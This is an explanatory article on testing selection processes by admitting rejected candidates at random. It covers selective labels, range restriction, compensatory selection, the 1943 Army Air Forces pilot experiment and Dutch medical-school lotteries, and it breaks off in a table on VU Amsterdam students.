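# Randomly accepting rejected candidates to test a selection process

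## Why the candidates who were accepted cannot show whether selection works

Random acceptance tests a selection process by admitting some candidates who would normally be rejected. The institution draws a small number of them by lot, gives them the same place, loan or job as everyone else, and records how they do. This fills a gap in the records of almost every selective institution, which don't include outcomes for rejected candidates.

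An institution sees outcomes only for the candidates it accepts. The selection rule is whatever decides who gets in, such as a test score with a cut-off, an interview panel, a judge or a statistical model. The candidates it turns down form the rejected pool, from the near misses to the weakest. A school sees how its own students do in their exams, and a bank sees whether its own borrowers repay, but neither sees how the people it refused would have done. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels, where a "label" is the outcome attached to a case. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues.

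The problem also occurs outside admissions. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical testing, child welfare assessment, hiring, student placement, credit and financial auditing among the fields where researchers have encountered it. A hospital learns whether a patient had the disease only if a doctor ordered the test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail decisions, where the judge knows every defendant's criminal history, but only the defendants released before trial have the chance to reoffend.

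D'Amour met a one-sided version of this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on very small loans. Human loan officers had made the past decisions, and the company had repayment records only for the loans they had approved. When the model would have refused one of those loans, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had repaid, but when it would have approved a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. The company could therefore find out whether the model caught bad loans, but not whether it spotted good borrowers whom the officers had missed, which is what a lender hoping to widen access to credit most needs to know.

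### A thousand applicants

Suppose a school receives 1,000 applications and accepts 100 people, and 70 of them succeed by its own standard. Whether its selection rule works depends on how many of the 900 rejected applicants would have succeeded in the same places, which the school does not know. If 630 would have, which is also 70%, the school could have chosen at random and done as well. If only 45 would have, or 5%, the rule is excellent. The results of the 100 accepted students would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show how well the rule works.

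Suppose the school accepts 50 of the 900 rejected candidates at random, on top of its usual 100, and 15 of those 50 succeed. The estimated success rate for the whole rejected pool is then 30%, or about 270 people. The estimate is loose because the sample is small. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 19% to 44%, so the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 395. Random choice matters because if the admissions office had picked the 50 it most regretted losing, it would have picked near misses, and their success rate would have been too high to represent the pool.

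The rule therefore does better than chance. About 340 of the original 1,000 candidates would succeed if accepted (the 70 accepted candidates who succeeded plus an estimated 270 of those rejected), so a lottery for the 100 places would have produced about 34 successes, compared with 70 under the rule. Even at the top of the interval, a lottery would have produced only about 46.

The school had 100 places and 70 successes, so even a perfect rule could have added only 30. The other 240 of the 270 missed successes would have been rejected whatever the school did. The 270 is nearly four times the number of successes the school got, but it does not measure how badly the rule performs.

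The pool's average success rate of 30% is the wrong figure even for deciding whether to add places. A school that added 50 places would fill them with marginal candidates, those whose scores lie close to the acceptance threshold, and their success rate is probably higher than 30%. The school cannot tell how much higher, since only five or six of its 50 randomly accepted students would come from the 100 applicants just below the threshold. It also has not learned how to pick the 30 extra successes that a perfect rule would find. To do that, it would need something in the application files that separates the 15 who succeeded from the 35 who did not, and with numbers this small, an analyst who keeps looking will always find differences, many of them due to chance.

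A place must also be the same however the student got it, a condition schools could easily break without noticing. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose statistical framework is the subject of D'Amour's commentary, state formally that a person's outcome may depend on the decision about that person, but not on how anyone reached that decision or on the decisions about other people. Schools would break this condition if teachers knew which students were admitted by lot and expected less of them, or if 50 additional students crowded the laboratories.

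### Estimating the missing outcomes without accepting anyone

In the example, random acceptance leads to 35 students failing. Could a statistician work out the missing outcomes from the school's existing files instead?

The usual approach is to estimate how rejected candidates would have done from accepted candidates who resemble them. This works if the files contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of candidate had some chance of acceptance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under assumptions like these, but derives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker saw things that nobody recorded. An interview panel meets neither condition, because it reacts to things no one writes down and would never accept some applicants. In *Learning under selective labels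 in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that the standard corrections for a biased sample often fail here even when the files are complete. For example, a school that has never accepted anyone with a test score under 40 has no such student to give extra weight to.

A range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose someone proposes a new selection rule for the school and backtests it by scoring past candidates and comparing the scores with known outcomes. From last year's 1,000 files, the new rule picks 100 people. The school accepted 60 of them, of whom 45 succeeded, and rejected the other 40. If all 40 would have failed, the new rule yields 45 successes, and if all would have succeeded, it yields 85. The existing rule yielded 70, so the new one could be much better or much worse. D'Amour calls cases like these 40 the ambiguous set, and in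 the simplest setting the width of the range is proportional to the share of all cases in that set. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial comparing two human-run procedures narrows the range but does not eliminate it, because each procedure accepts some people whom the other would have refused.

Repeating the exercise every year does not help either if each new rule is based only on the people the previous rule accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a small constructed example in which every available model accepts only people with one particular characteristic, all of whom turn out to have the same outcome. On that evidence, the most extreme model always looks best, and later observations cannot correct this because the people whose outcomes would do so are never accepted.

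### Range restriction

Many institutions check only whether, among the students they accepted, those with higher scores did better. They compute the correlation between the selection score and the later outcome, a number between −1 and 1 that psychologists call the validity of the score. If it is near zero, people propose dropping the test.

A correlation measured only among accepted candidates is nearly always too low, because those candidates resemble one another. This weakening of a correlation when only high scorers are observed is called range restriction. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, compares it to studying the effect of age on running speed using only college students. Such a study would find very little effect, because the students are all about the same age and other factors decide who is fastest, even though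 toddlers and octogenarians run more slowly.

There is a standard correction, which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1903 and which most researchers know from the psychologist Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook, where it is Case II:

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the accepted, R is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and U is the standard deviation of the score (its typical spread) among all applicants divided by its standard deviation among the accepted. If r = 0.3 and U = 2, R is about 0.53.

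The formula comes from splitting the variance in outcomes into the part that scores account for and the part that comes from everything else. If the score and the outcome are both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 among the accepted, a correlation of 0.3 means that one extra point of score goes with 0.3 extra points of outcome. Scores then account for 0.3², or 9%, of the variance in outcomes among accepted students, and everything else contributes the other 0.91. Among all applicants the scores spread twice as widely, so they account for four times as much variance, 0.36, while everything else still contributes 0.91. Scores therefore account for 0.36 of a total variance of 1.27, or about 28%, and the correlation is the square root of that share, 0.53.

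That calculation depends on three assumptions. An extra point of score must predict the same improvement in outcomes at the bottom of the scale as at the top, though the school has seen outcomes only at the top. The "everything else" must vary as much among weak applicants as among strong ones. And the school must have selected on the score alone, so that accepted and rejected applicants differ in nothing else that matters.

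Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, point out that employers and schools rarely select on the score alone. Selection usually also depends on letters, impressions and the candidates' own choices, much of which nobody has quantified. In these cases, the Case II formula typically gives an estimate that is still too low. On this reasoning, Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, concluded that earlier research summaries had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

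Sackett, Zhang and colleagues have since argued that the error is mostly in the other direction. In about 80% of the studies behind those summaries, researchers gave the test to people already in the job, whom the employer had hired by some other means. These employees' scores usually vary only a little less than applicants' scores, so U is close to 1. Analysts had nonetheless applied values of U from the minority of studies that tested applicants before hiring, where the restriction can be severe. The revised estimate for cognitive ability was 0.20 lower than the figure the field had relied on since 1998, though newer data account for some of the revisions. Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but advise leaving the correlation uncorrected unless there is a sound basis for estimating the restriction. Others dispute how small the restriction is among people already in the job, which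 seems to me a disagreement about U that algebra will not settle.

The correction for range restriction has worked well where researchers knew exactly how people had been selected. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021), a report for the US Air Force, describes a 1994 exercise in which Held and Foley computed the validity of aptitude scores for an unselected group, then for smaller and smaller selected portions of it, down to a tenth. The raw correlation fell steadily, and the corrected figure was closer to the true one every time. The US Army Air Forces had gone further in 1943 by sending a group into pilot training regardless of their test scores. An ordinary school has neither advantage, so it must assume that the linear relationship it sees among its own students also holds for lower-scoring people it has never taught.

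### Compensatory selection

The formula can fail to detect a good test. If r is zero, R is zero whatever the value of U, and a good test can have a correlation of zero among the accepted candidates.

Suppose the school marks a test and a set of references out of ten each and accepts anyone whose total is 15 or more. Suppose too that both marks matter equally for success. An applicant who scores 6 on the test needs at least 9 for references, while one who scores 10 needs only 5. If both just reach the threshold, they have the same prospects. A committee looking back would find low scorers doing as well as high scorers, because the low scorers it accepted had stronger references, and might wrongly conclude that the test was useless.

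Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) named this effect in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*. They illustrate it with professional basketball, where height helps. Among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, they found no significant correlation between height and points scored, because short players reach the league only by being exceptional at something else. They then simulated ten million applicants whose chance of finishing a degree depended on four traits. A simulated admissions office accepted the top tenth on the sum of test scores, grades, letters and a personal statement. In one version, where the test was valid and overlapped somewhat with the other measures, the correlation between test score and finishing the degree was 0.003 among accepted students. Ordinary range restriction does not explain this, since those students covered nearly 80% of the range of scores.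 Dropping the test still lowered the share of accepted students who finished from 62.8% to 60.8%.

Huber and colleagues conclude, surprisingly, that a correlation of zero among the accepted is evidence that a test works. In their simulations, a worthless test that the committee nevertheless used produced a negative correlation, even when the committee rejected only 5% of applicants, because people who got in on the strength of a meaningless score were weaker in everything else. I would put less weight on this inference than they do. It requires that the committee really did trade the test off against other measures that predict success, and a school seldom knows whether its other measures do. They also acknowledge that pooling programmes that differ in selectivity and financial support could produce a zero, or even a positive, correlation for a worthless test.

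The American Astronomical Society passed a resolution calling on graduate programmes to drop or play down the GRE, the standard American test for graduate admission, after critics had pointed to successful astronomers with low scores. Small simulated admissions in which performance depended on two qualities and programmes took the top 23%. The simulations show that successful astronomers with low scores are to be expected if the test is valid and other things matter too. Depending on how programmes weighted the two qualities, the correlation among those admitted could be weak or even negative. When Miller and colleagues reported in 2019 that GRE scores do not help predict who completes a physics PhD, Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, accused them of range restriction and a bias close to the one described here, among other errors. Data on admitted students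 are therefore poor evidence for or against the GRE.

Random acceptance breaks the pattern because it does not depend on references, so low scorers who enter by lottery were not chosen for a strength that makes up for their scores. A correlation within these 50 students alone would still mislead, because high scorers in the rejected pool tend to have bad references. The school therefore has to combine them with the 100 ordinary students, counting each of the 50 students 18 times, since each represents 18 of the 900 rejected candidates, and each ordinary student once. This is inverse probability weighting, which counts each sampled case as one divided by its chance of being sampled.

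### Doing well and gaining most

So far, success has meant success after acceptance. A school may instead care about the gain from acceptance, which is how much better a candidate does if accepted than the same candidate would do if rejected. One applicant might have a 90% chance of a degree if accepted and an 85% chance if rejected, because another college will take her. A second applicant's chances might be 60% and 20%. The first is more likely to graduate, but the second gains far more from acceptance, 40 percentage points compared with 5. A rule can be very good at finding applicants like the first and add almost nothing to the number of graduates in the country.

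Gandil and Leuven (2022), in *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device*, measured both how well admitted students did and how much admission helped them. In Denmark, university programmes fill some places by school grades and others by criteria such as essays, tests and interviews. The study compared applicants just above each cut-off with applicants just below it, who are alike in nearly everything except admission. About 50% of those just admitted on grades finished the programme, and the rate was 2 percentage points higher for those just admitted on the alternative criteria. About 81% of each group finished a degree of some kind. But admission raised the chance of finishing any degree by 4 percentage points more for the second group, because they were less likely to finish one if rejected.

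Whether the expected outcome or the gain from acceptance matters depends on who is selecting. A bank wants its money back and has little reason to care what a refused applicant does next, while a charity that gives scholarships presumably wants to know what would have happened without them. Estimating the gain also takes more data. In the example of the thousand applicants, the 15 successes out of 50 are enough to estimate the expected outcome if a rejected applicant is accepted. To estimate the gain, the school must also trace the 850 whom the lottery passed over and find out how many earned a degree elsewhere. If 170 of them (20%) did, acceptance raised the chance of a degree by about 10 percentage points for the average member of the rejected pool. The gain for the 100 whom the rule chose would remain unknown, because the school turned none of them away.

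Gandil and Leuven found that most of the advantage of the alternative criteria came from who applied under them, and little came from choosing better among those applicants. No draw from the existing applicants would reveal this, because changing the criteria also changes who applies.

### Other ways of seeing the missing outcomes

Random acceptance is the most direct remedy, but an institution can also set aside a holdout group, a randomly chosen share of candidates to whom it does not apply the selection rule. Everyone in the group is accepted, including people the rule would have accepted anyway, so the group's results show on a small scale what would happen without the rule.

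Sometimes an outside event causes rejected candidates to be accepted, which researchers call a natural experiment. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the medical school at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom the school had already rejected largely because of impressions from interviews (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013, *Belief in the unstructured interview*). Cut-offs like the Danish ones allow a similar test for marginal candidates, and researchers studying bail have used the fact that some judges release more defendants than others.

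A backtest is the cheapest of the four because it needs only old files. It may be enough to test a rule that is simply stricter than the old one. It can also work for a more lenient rule if rejected candidates can still have the outcome being measured and someone records it. For example, a founder who loses a business competition may still build the company, but a refused loan has no repayment history.

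## Pilot training in 1943: sending in everyone regardless of test scores

In the autumn of 1943 the US Army Air Forces began training 1,143 men as pilots regardless of their scores on its selection tests. Of these, 265 (23%) qualified as pilots. Because the Air Forces knew the score and outcome of nearly every man, it could see how its selection rule worked across the whole range of applicants, including those it would normally have rejected.

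That rule had two stages. Before the war the Air Forces had asked for two years of college, a physical examination and an interview with a flight surgeon. When they needed far more aircrew, they dropped the college requirement and introduced the AAF Qualifying Examination, a paper test of up to three hours. According to *Stanines*, an Army Air Forces booklet on the programme, well over a million men took it and about 650,000 passed. In the second stage, those who passed took six to eight hours of further paper tests and spent 90 minutes on apparatus that measured coordination and reaction time. Psychologists turned the results into a grade called a stanine, from 1 (low) to 9 (high), for each job in the crew. This section concerns the pilot stanine.

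At first the Air Forces used the grades only to steer men towards a suitable job. From December 1942 it also required a minimum grade, which it raised repeatedly. By the end of 1944 it was turning away about 70% of the new trainees who took the second set of tests.

Robert Thorndike, whose later textbook spread the correction for range restriction, wrote the fullest account of the experiment as a chapter of DuBois's *The Classification Program* (1947). He thought that formulas should supplement real outcomes, not replace them. Results from actual men convince laymen more than calculations of what would have happened, and the assumptions behind those calculations ought to be checked. Statisticians had also not fully worked out how to correct for several screens in a row. *A Summary of the Technical Pilot Selection Literature* (Damos, 2011) adds that the psychologists needed to show that the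 tests were useful, because they were costly and awkward to run.

The idea predates 1943. *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, a 1926 manual by Walter Bingham and Max Freyd, advised that applicants be "hired for experimental purposes regardless of their test scores" when a firm's existing workers were too few or too alike for the firm to evaluate a test on them.

John Flanagan, who ran the Psychological Branch in the Air Surgeon's office, proposed the experiment in May 1943, and several officers objected. Some regular officers thought it unwise to look for serious defects in procedures that everyone accepted and that seemed to work. Others wanted to leave such research for peacetime, or thought the tests had already proved their value. One officer saw a contradiction in admitting a thousand men regardless of score while the same psychologists were asking for higher minimum scores. The two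 requests were consistent, because each rise in the minimum excludes more men, whose outcomes then can't be observed. The psychologists replied that the procedures were imperfect and that they could not improve them without such a check. The Air Forces approved the study on 21 June 1943.

### Recruiting ordinary applicants

About 40 recruiting boards across the country received quotas of 20 to 75 men, based on how many each region had been supplying. The quotas totaled 1,450, to allow for losses and still reach the target of more than a thousand. An officer from the Psychological Branch visited every board to explain the procedure.

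The boards offered applicants a waiver. Cadets normally spent about five months on a college course before starting flight training, but a man who signed the waiver could skip the course, draw a cadet's pay of $75 a month sooner and have an earlier chance to earn his wings. Everyone who signed took the Qualifying Examination, but the board accepted any man who then passed the physical examination and had no criminal record, however badly he had done on the test. Headquarters also told the examining doctors not to reject anyone for doing poorly in the psychiatric interview, which was part of the physical.

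This group resembled a holdout group, but the men were not chosen at random. The boards took eligible volunteers until they had filled their quotas, so the claim that these men were typical applicants rests on comparing them with earlier ones. Their scores on the Qualifying Examination spread about as widely as those of earlier unscreened applicants, which supports the claim, and 532 of the 1,270 men with a recorded score (42%) fell below the pass mark. The waiver may still have attracted men who were in more of a hurry than the average applicant, a difference the scores would not measure.

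Missing the five-month college course also left the group less prepared than other cadets. The course covered mathematics and physics, partly to make up for the dropped education requirement, and 99 of the men later failed their academic subjects in preflight school, the classroom stage before flying began. Some of them might have passed if they had taken the course, so the 23% probably understates how unscreened men would have done on the normal route.

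### Losses before training began

The boards recruited 1,311 men, of whom 1,275 reached the second set of tests and 1,143 started training. If the 13% lost before training had been mostly weak or mostly strong candidates, the remaining group would no longer have represented the applicants.

Thorndike could not trace every loss. The later, more thorough physical examination probably caught defects that the first had missed, and some men seem to have travelled to their bases alone or in small groups, where nobody recognised them as part of the experiment. A few doctors rejected men for their psychiatric ratings despite the order. These psychiatric rejections are the most worrying for the design, because they let part of the old selection rule back in. Physical rejections do less harm because ordinary applicants faced the same examination, and so do administrative losses, which were close to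 random.

The psychologists checked for bias from dropouts by comparing the average scores of the 1,143 men who started training with those of all 1,275 who took the tests. On nearly every test the averages differed by less than two hundredths of a standard deviation, and only one difference exceeded five hundredths. The men who dropped out had therefore scored much like those who stayed. Other institutions can easily copy this check if they record scores before anyone can leave. However, it covers only what the tests measured and leaves out the 36 men who disappeared before taking them.

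A second check is to consider both extremes for the 132 men lost between the tests and the start of training. The graduation rate would have been 31% if all of them would have become pilots and 21% if none would have. Even at the higher rate, more than two-thirds of the unscreened men would have failed.

### What the flying schools knew

An instructor who knows that a student failed the entrance test may give up on him early, and the test then appears to have predicted the failure. To prevent this, the Air Forces told people about the project only if their duties required it, and trained the men in ordinary classes at many different schools. Clerks also left the test grades off the men's service records so that instructors could not look them up.

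The Army Air Forces booklet overstates the concealment when it describes the men as "mixed unrecognizably" with the other cadets. Their files had no grades but included a note that they had qualified under a letter of 10 July 1943, and headquarters had asked to be told whenever a man with such a file failed. The men knew that they had skipped the college course, though Thorndike saw no sign that they knew the real purpose of the group.

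A school could therefore have worked out that a man belonged to a special group, but not whether he was a strong or weak candidate, since more than half the group had passed the Qualifying Examination. Prejudice against the group would have lowered the graduation rates of high and low scorers alike and left the gap between them roughly intact, so the 23% graduation rate is more open to doubt than the evidence that the tests worked. Hiding the scores from whoever judges the outcome matters more than hiding who belongs to the sample, although a study should do both if it can.

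### What happened to the men

Graduation rose steeply with the pilot grade.

| Pilot grade | Started training | Graduated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 442 | 16 | 4% |
| 4 to 6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 7 to 9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| All | 1,143 | 265 | 23% |

None of the 150 men with a grade of 1 graduated, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Of the 98 men with a grade of 8 or 9, counting bonus points for earlier flying experience, only 15 failed or quit for reasons the tests aimed to predict.

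Of the 878 men who did not finish, about 590 flew too poorly, 99 failed their classroom subjects, about 65 asked to leave or were afraid of flying, and 122 left for medical or administrative reasons. Leaving out the last two groups, Damos puts the failure rate at about 73%, close to the rate between the wars.

The first screen, the Qualifying Examination, also helped predict who would graduate. DuBois records that 45 of the 520 men who had failed it graduated (9%), compared with 211 of the 751 who had passed (28%). These totals are larger than the number who started training, so they evidently include men who dropped out earlier, and both rates would be a little higher among the men who started. Either way, a man who passed was about three times as likely to become a pilot.

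The correlation between pilot grade and success was 0.66, a figure that leaves out the men who departed for medical or administrative reasons. It is a biserial correlation, a type designed for outcomes that are either pass or fail. It assumes that an underlying flying ability follows a bell curve, that the schools passed everyone above some point on it, and it estimates how closely the score tracks that ability. To convert it into an ordinary correlation with passing or failing, one multiplies it by

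h / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share who passed and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that separates passes from failures. Here p is 0.26 and h is about 0.32, so the multiplier is 0.74 and the ordinary correlation is about 0.49. A reader who sets the 0.66 beside an ordinary correlation from some other study will overrate the pilot tests.

In the same group, the biserial correlation was 0.50 for the Qualifying Examination, 0.31 for the army's general intelligence test, about 0.2 for years of education, on which the pre-war rule had relied, and 0.03 for age. The psychologists then worked out the best possible weights for the tests in the pilot grade, which raised its correlation from 0.66 to 0.69. Thorndike expected some of that gain to vanish in a new group, because weights chosen after the event also fit chance features of the sample. The original weights, at least,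 did not have the serious defects that some officers had feared.

Because the experiment produced outcomes for men at every grade, planners could also backtest any minimum grade. With no minimum, the Air Forces would have had to train about 430 men to get 100 pilots. A minimum of 4 would have cut that to about 280 trainees, drawn from about 460 physically fit applicants. A minimum of 7 would have cut it to about 180 trainees, but drawn from more than 1,000 applicants, and would have turned away 152 of the 265 men who graduated. The better choice depends on whether applicants or training places are scarcer, which the experiment could not settle, but planners could use the results to estimate how many more applicants they would need to reduce the number of trainees by a given amount.

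Regular cadets provide a rough comparison. In one class of 7,164 with no previous flying experience, 1,585 (22%) failed for poor flying or fear, or left at their own request. Of the 891 men in the experiment who reached flying school, 629 (71%) failed or left for these reasons. Screening accounts for much of the gap, but the regular cadets had probably also had more preparation.

Cadets at West Point, the army's officer academy, provide another comparison because they could enter pilot training without a minimum score if they wanted to and were physically fit. In the spring of 1942, aviation cadets, few of whom had taken any aptitude test, failed nearly twice as often as the West Point cadets who trained alongside them. By 1944 and 1945, when aviation cadets needed a minimum pilot grade, they failed slightly less often than the West Point cadets. This fits the experiment, but it is weaker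 evidence because the West Point classes changed from year to year.

### Creating range restriction on purpose

Because men were admitted regardless of their scores, the psychologists could also measure how much an earlier screen distorts the validity of later tests. For 1,036 men, they calculated how well each test predicted success up to the end of primary training (the first flying course), then repeated the calculation without the men who had failed the Qualifying Examination. The correlations fell by about 0.05 on average, and the pilot grade's correlation fell by about the same amount.

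Tests that correlated more strongly with the examination lost more validity when the men who failed it were excluded. A paper test of general information, mostly about aviation, had a correlation of 0.63 with the examination, and its validity dropped from 0.46 to 0.35. An apparatus test called Rudder Control had a correlation of only 0.22, and its validity stayed at 0.40. Excluding the men who failed the examination removed many of the low scorers in general information but left the spread of rudder scores almost as wide as before.

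This reversed the ranking of the two tests. General information was the better predictor among all the men, but Rudder Control was better among those who had passed the examination. An analyst with records only for accepted cadets would have concluded that the paper test was weaker and might have dropped it. A minimum pilot grade would have distorted the results even more, because it removes men based directly on the score being validated.

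### Thirty-one men who defied their scores

Some results sharply contradicted the tests. Fifteen men with pilot grades of 8 or 9 had failed, and 16 men with grades of 2 or 3 had graduated. In the summer of 1945 an aviation psychologist spent about three months studying these 31 cases. He visited the schools, collected grades, sickness records and reports of test flights, and interviewed every man. He hoped to find something the tests had missed that could be made into a new test.

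Twelve of the 15 high scorers who failed were 23 or older, compared with two of the 16 low scorers who graduated. Eight of the men who failed were or had been married, compared with two of those who graduated. When the psychologists looked for the same patterns among the many men with middling grades, neither age nor marriage made the difference that the small groups had suggested. Without that check, they might have started to prefer younger, unmarried men.

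The investigator attributed these results mainly to character. He reported that nearly all the low scorers who graduated were highly motivated and determined, and that about half of the high scorers who failed lacked motivation. He also blamed poor or unsympathetic instructors for perhaps a third of the failures and credited good or considerate ones in two-thirds of the unexpected successes. These judgements deserve caution because he knew how each man's training had ended before he interviewed him. Thorndike also noted that the men's own reasons might be rationalisations, and most of the instructors had moved on or barely remembered the students.

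The character theory was also tested more directly, because every man had a psychiatric interview before training that was meant to reveal emotional maturity and motivation. The interviewers rated as unsatisfactory only one of the high scorers who later failed, and four of the low scorers who later graduated. If character did decide these cases, the interview did not detect it.

Illness on the day of the test did not explain the surprises either. Only one man said he had been ill, with an abscessed tooth, and by then his superiors rated him a rather poor pilot. The 31 studies produced no new test. The psychologists concluded that the Air Forces needed better teaching and better ways of deciding who passed before it could expect much more from refining the selection tests.

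### What it cost

Of the 1,143 training places, 878 produced no pilot. If all the places had gone to men with grades of 7 to 9 who graduated at the same 57% rate, they would have produced about 650 pilots instead of 265. That comparison overstates the real loss, since the minimum pilot grade in November 1943 was 5, and men with grades of 5 and 6 graduated less often. Still, the experiment probably left the Air Forces with hundreds fewer pilots during a war, which makes the objection about peacetime research easier to understand.

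Twenty of the men had accidents in training aircraft, and four of these accidents were fatal. All four fatal accidents involved men with grades below 7, but the details give little support to the idea that the experiment put unfit men in danger. Three of the four men had pilot grades of 5 or 6, which met the minimum then in force. Three of the accidents happened while the men were breaking flying regulations. In the fourth, the aircraft stalled on its approach to land, and the instructor took over too late to save it.

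The remaining accident figures are just as hard to interpret. The men with grades below 7 had 152 graduates and 15 of the 20 accidents, while those with grades of 7 or above had 113 graduates and five accidents. The low scorers had about twice as many accidents per graduate, but fewer per man who started training (1.6% against 2.5%), presumably because so many of them left before they had flown much. Accidents per hour flown would be a fairer measure, but even that would be imprecise with only 20 accidents.

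The men had volunteered to become pilots, and they signed a waiver that mentioned the shorter course. It did not mention that the Air Forces would ignore their test results, or that many of them were likely to fail. Withholding this protected the measurement but denied the men the chance to weigh the risk. An institution that copies the design today would have to decide how much to tell applicants.

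### What the experiment could not settle

The outcome was clear by the standards of selection research, since a man either earned his wings or did not, and the result was known for nearly everyone. But instructors and check pilots decided who passed, so a man's result depended partly on which of them he got, and the pilot grade could not predict that.

Everyone had to pass the physical examination, so the experiment also could not test whether the medical standards were any good. A wartime report for the Civil Aeronautics Administration studied that question by following British student pilots who trained in the United States, some of whom would have failed the American medical standards.

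The group also did not represent young men in general. They had chosen to apply for a demanding job with a reputation for high standards, and they averaged 113 on the army's general intelligence test, which was centred on 100. The 23% applies to people who thought they had a chance. If the Air Forces had trained a thousand random conscripts instead, fewer would presumably have graduated, and the tests might have predicted better or worse.

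The experiment's largest limitation was that it measured success in training, while the Air Forces wanted good combat pilots. Research teams went to Europe and the Pacific to compare test scores with bombing errors, victories, ratings and casualties, and found only small relationships. According to the booklet, this was because luck, weather, enemy action and other crew members also affect such measures. Range restriction is another likely reason, since the men who reached combat had passed the tests, flight school and usually a further course on the aircraft they would fly. Even the 1943 group could have contributed few low scorers to a study of combat, because only 16 of the 442 men with grades of 1 to 3 became pilots.

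## Medical schools: rejected applicants who were admitted by lottery

From 2000 to 2017, Dutch medical schools taught some of the applicants they had just rejected. Each school chose part of its intake through its own selection procedure, and a national lottery filled most of the other places. An applicant rejected by a school could enter the lottery the same year and win a place there. These students sat the same exams as the students the school had chosen, so the schools could compare the two groups. Unlike the Army Air Forces in 1943, the Dutch government had not set this up as a test, but researchers at several schools used it as one and reached different conclusions.

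### Selection first, then a lottery

Dutch students start medicine straight from secondary school. The degree lasts six years, three for a bachelor's and three for a master's, and the government pays for most of it. Until 1972 anyone with the right schooling could enrol. As applications and costs grew, the government capped the number of places and allocated them by lottery (ten Cate, 2021, *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees*). About one applicant in three got in, and losers could try again in each of the next two years. In 1996 a school-leaver with outstanding marks lost for the third time and appealed. The case caused public anger, and the government began to let schools choose some of their own students.

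Under the mixed system that followed, an applicant with an average school grade of 8 or more out of 10 got a place automatically. Everyone else could apply for selection at one medical school, which at first could fill up to half its places that way. Rejected applicants then entered the lottery, along with people who had not tried for selection. The lottery gave four grade bands weights of 3, 4, 6 and 9, so someone with an average of 7.8 had three times the chance of someone with an average of 6. Winners went to the school they preferred if it had room.

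The lottery accepted rejected applicants at random, but it gave those with higher grades better odds. If a school's rejected applicants were spread equally over the four grade bands, their average grade would be about 6.9, while lottery winners would average about 7.2. Inverse probability weighting could correct for this by giving each student from the lowest band three times the weight of one from the highest. The Dutch researchers mostly adjusted for grades instead, or checked that the groups had similar grades. That changes the question slightly, to whether the selection procedure provided any information that grades did not.

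Some rejected applicants also won places at other schools, and the school that had rejected them has no record of how they did. Even so, the lottery did not depend on the school's verdict. The medical school at Houston, by contrast, did not use a lottery to choose the 50 rejected applicants it had to admit in 1979. DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that these students did about as well as the school's first choices, but without a lottery they represent only the low-ranked applicants who accepted a late offer.

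### Maastricht: a consistent but modest advantage

Schreurs, Cleutjens and colleagues (2018), in *Selection into medicine*, followed the students who entered Maastricht's medical school from 2011 to 2013 through the three-year bachelor's degree. They compared 401 students the school had selected with 291 it had rejected who then got in through the lottery. More than 98% of the applicants it rejected entered the lottery, so very few opted out of the comparison at that point.

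The designers of the procedure started from CanMEDS, a Canadian list of the competences a doctor needs, and worked backwards to tasks that a school-leaver could attempt. Applicants first filled in an online portfolio, in which their school record counted for 40% of the mark, their extracurricular activities for 40%, and their knowledge and opinions of Maastricht's course and its style of teaching for 20%. The school then invited twice as many people as it had places to a selection day, where they watched eight to ten short videos of difficult situations and answered questions designed to assess qualities such as empathy and collaboration. They also did eight aptitude tasks, such as applying newly learned information. The school ranked them on their average score for the day.

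The researchers compared the two groups on 30 measures, controlling for sex and year of entry. Selected students did significantly better on 11 measures and better on another 15 by margins that could have been due to chance. The groups were level on two measures, and the rejected students did slightly better on the other two. The clearest difference was in the third-year practical exam, which tests how students deal with patients in simulated situations. In that exam, 53% of the selected students earned the top mark, against 38% of the rejected ones. Average grades on first-year written tests differed only slightly, at 7.00 for selected students and 6.85 for rejected ones. Dropout was 3.5% against 6.2%, but so few students left that the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups had entered with an average school grade of 6.9, so differences in school grades do not explain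 the results.

Schreurs and colleagues also ran a sign test, which counts how many differences favour each group and ignores their size. If selection made no difference, each measure would be equally likely to favour either group, and 26 of 28 favouring the same one would be extremely rare. But the test assumes that the measures are independent, and these were not. All 30 describe the same 692 people, and a student who does well in one exam tends to do well in the next. Several also come from the same grade, such as the share who failed an exam and the share who got top marks in it. If the selected group had been slightly stronger by luck, most of the measures would have favoured it. The evidence for a real difference is therefore good, but weaker than the sign test suggests.

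### VU Amsterdam: no significant difference from 57 students

*Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (Vos, Wouters and colleagues, 2019) covers four earlier intakes, from 2006 to 2009, at the medical school of Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. The school's selection procedure began with a portfolio of extracurricular activities and a statement of motivation. Applicants who scored high enough received study material, attended a lecture and took five multiple-choice tests a week later. The researchers knew at which point each lottery student had left the procedure, so they could compare four groups of lottery students with the selected students.

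| How the student got in | Students | Finished in three years | Finished in four years | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the school | 416 | 64.2% | 81.5% | 7.5% |
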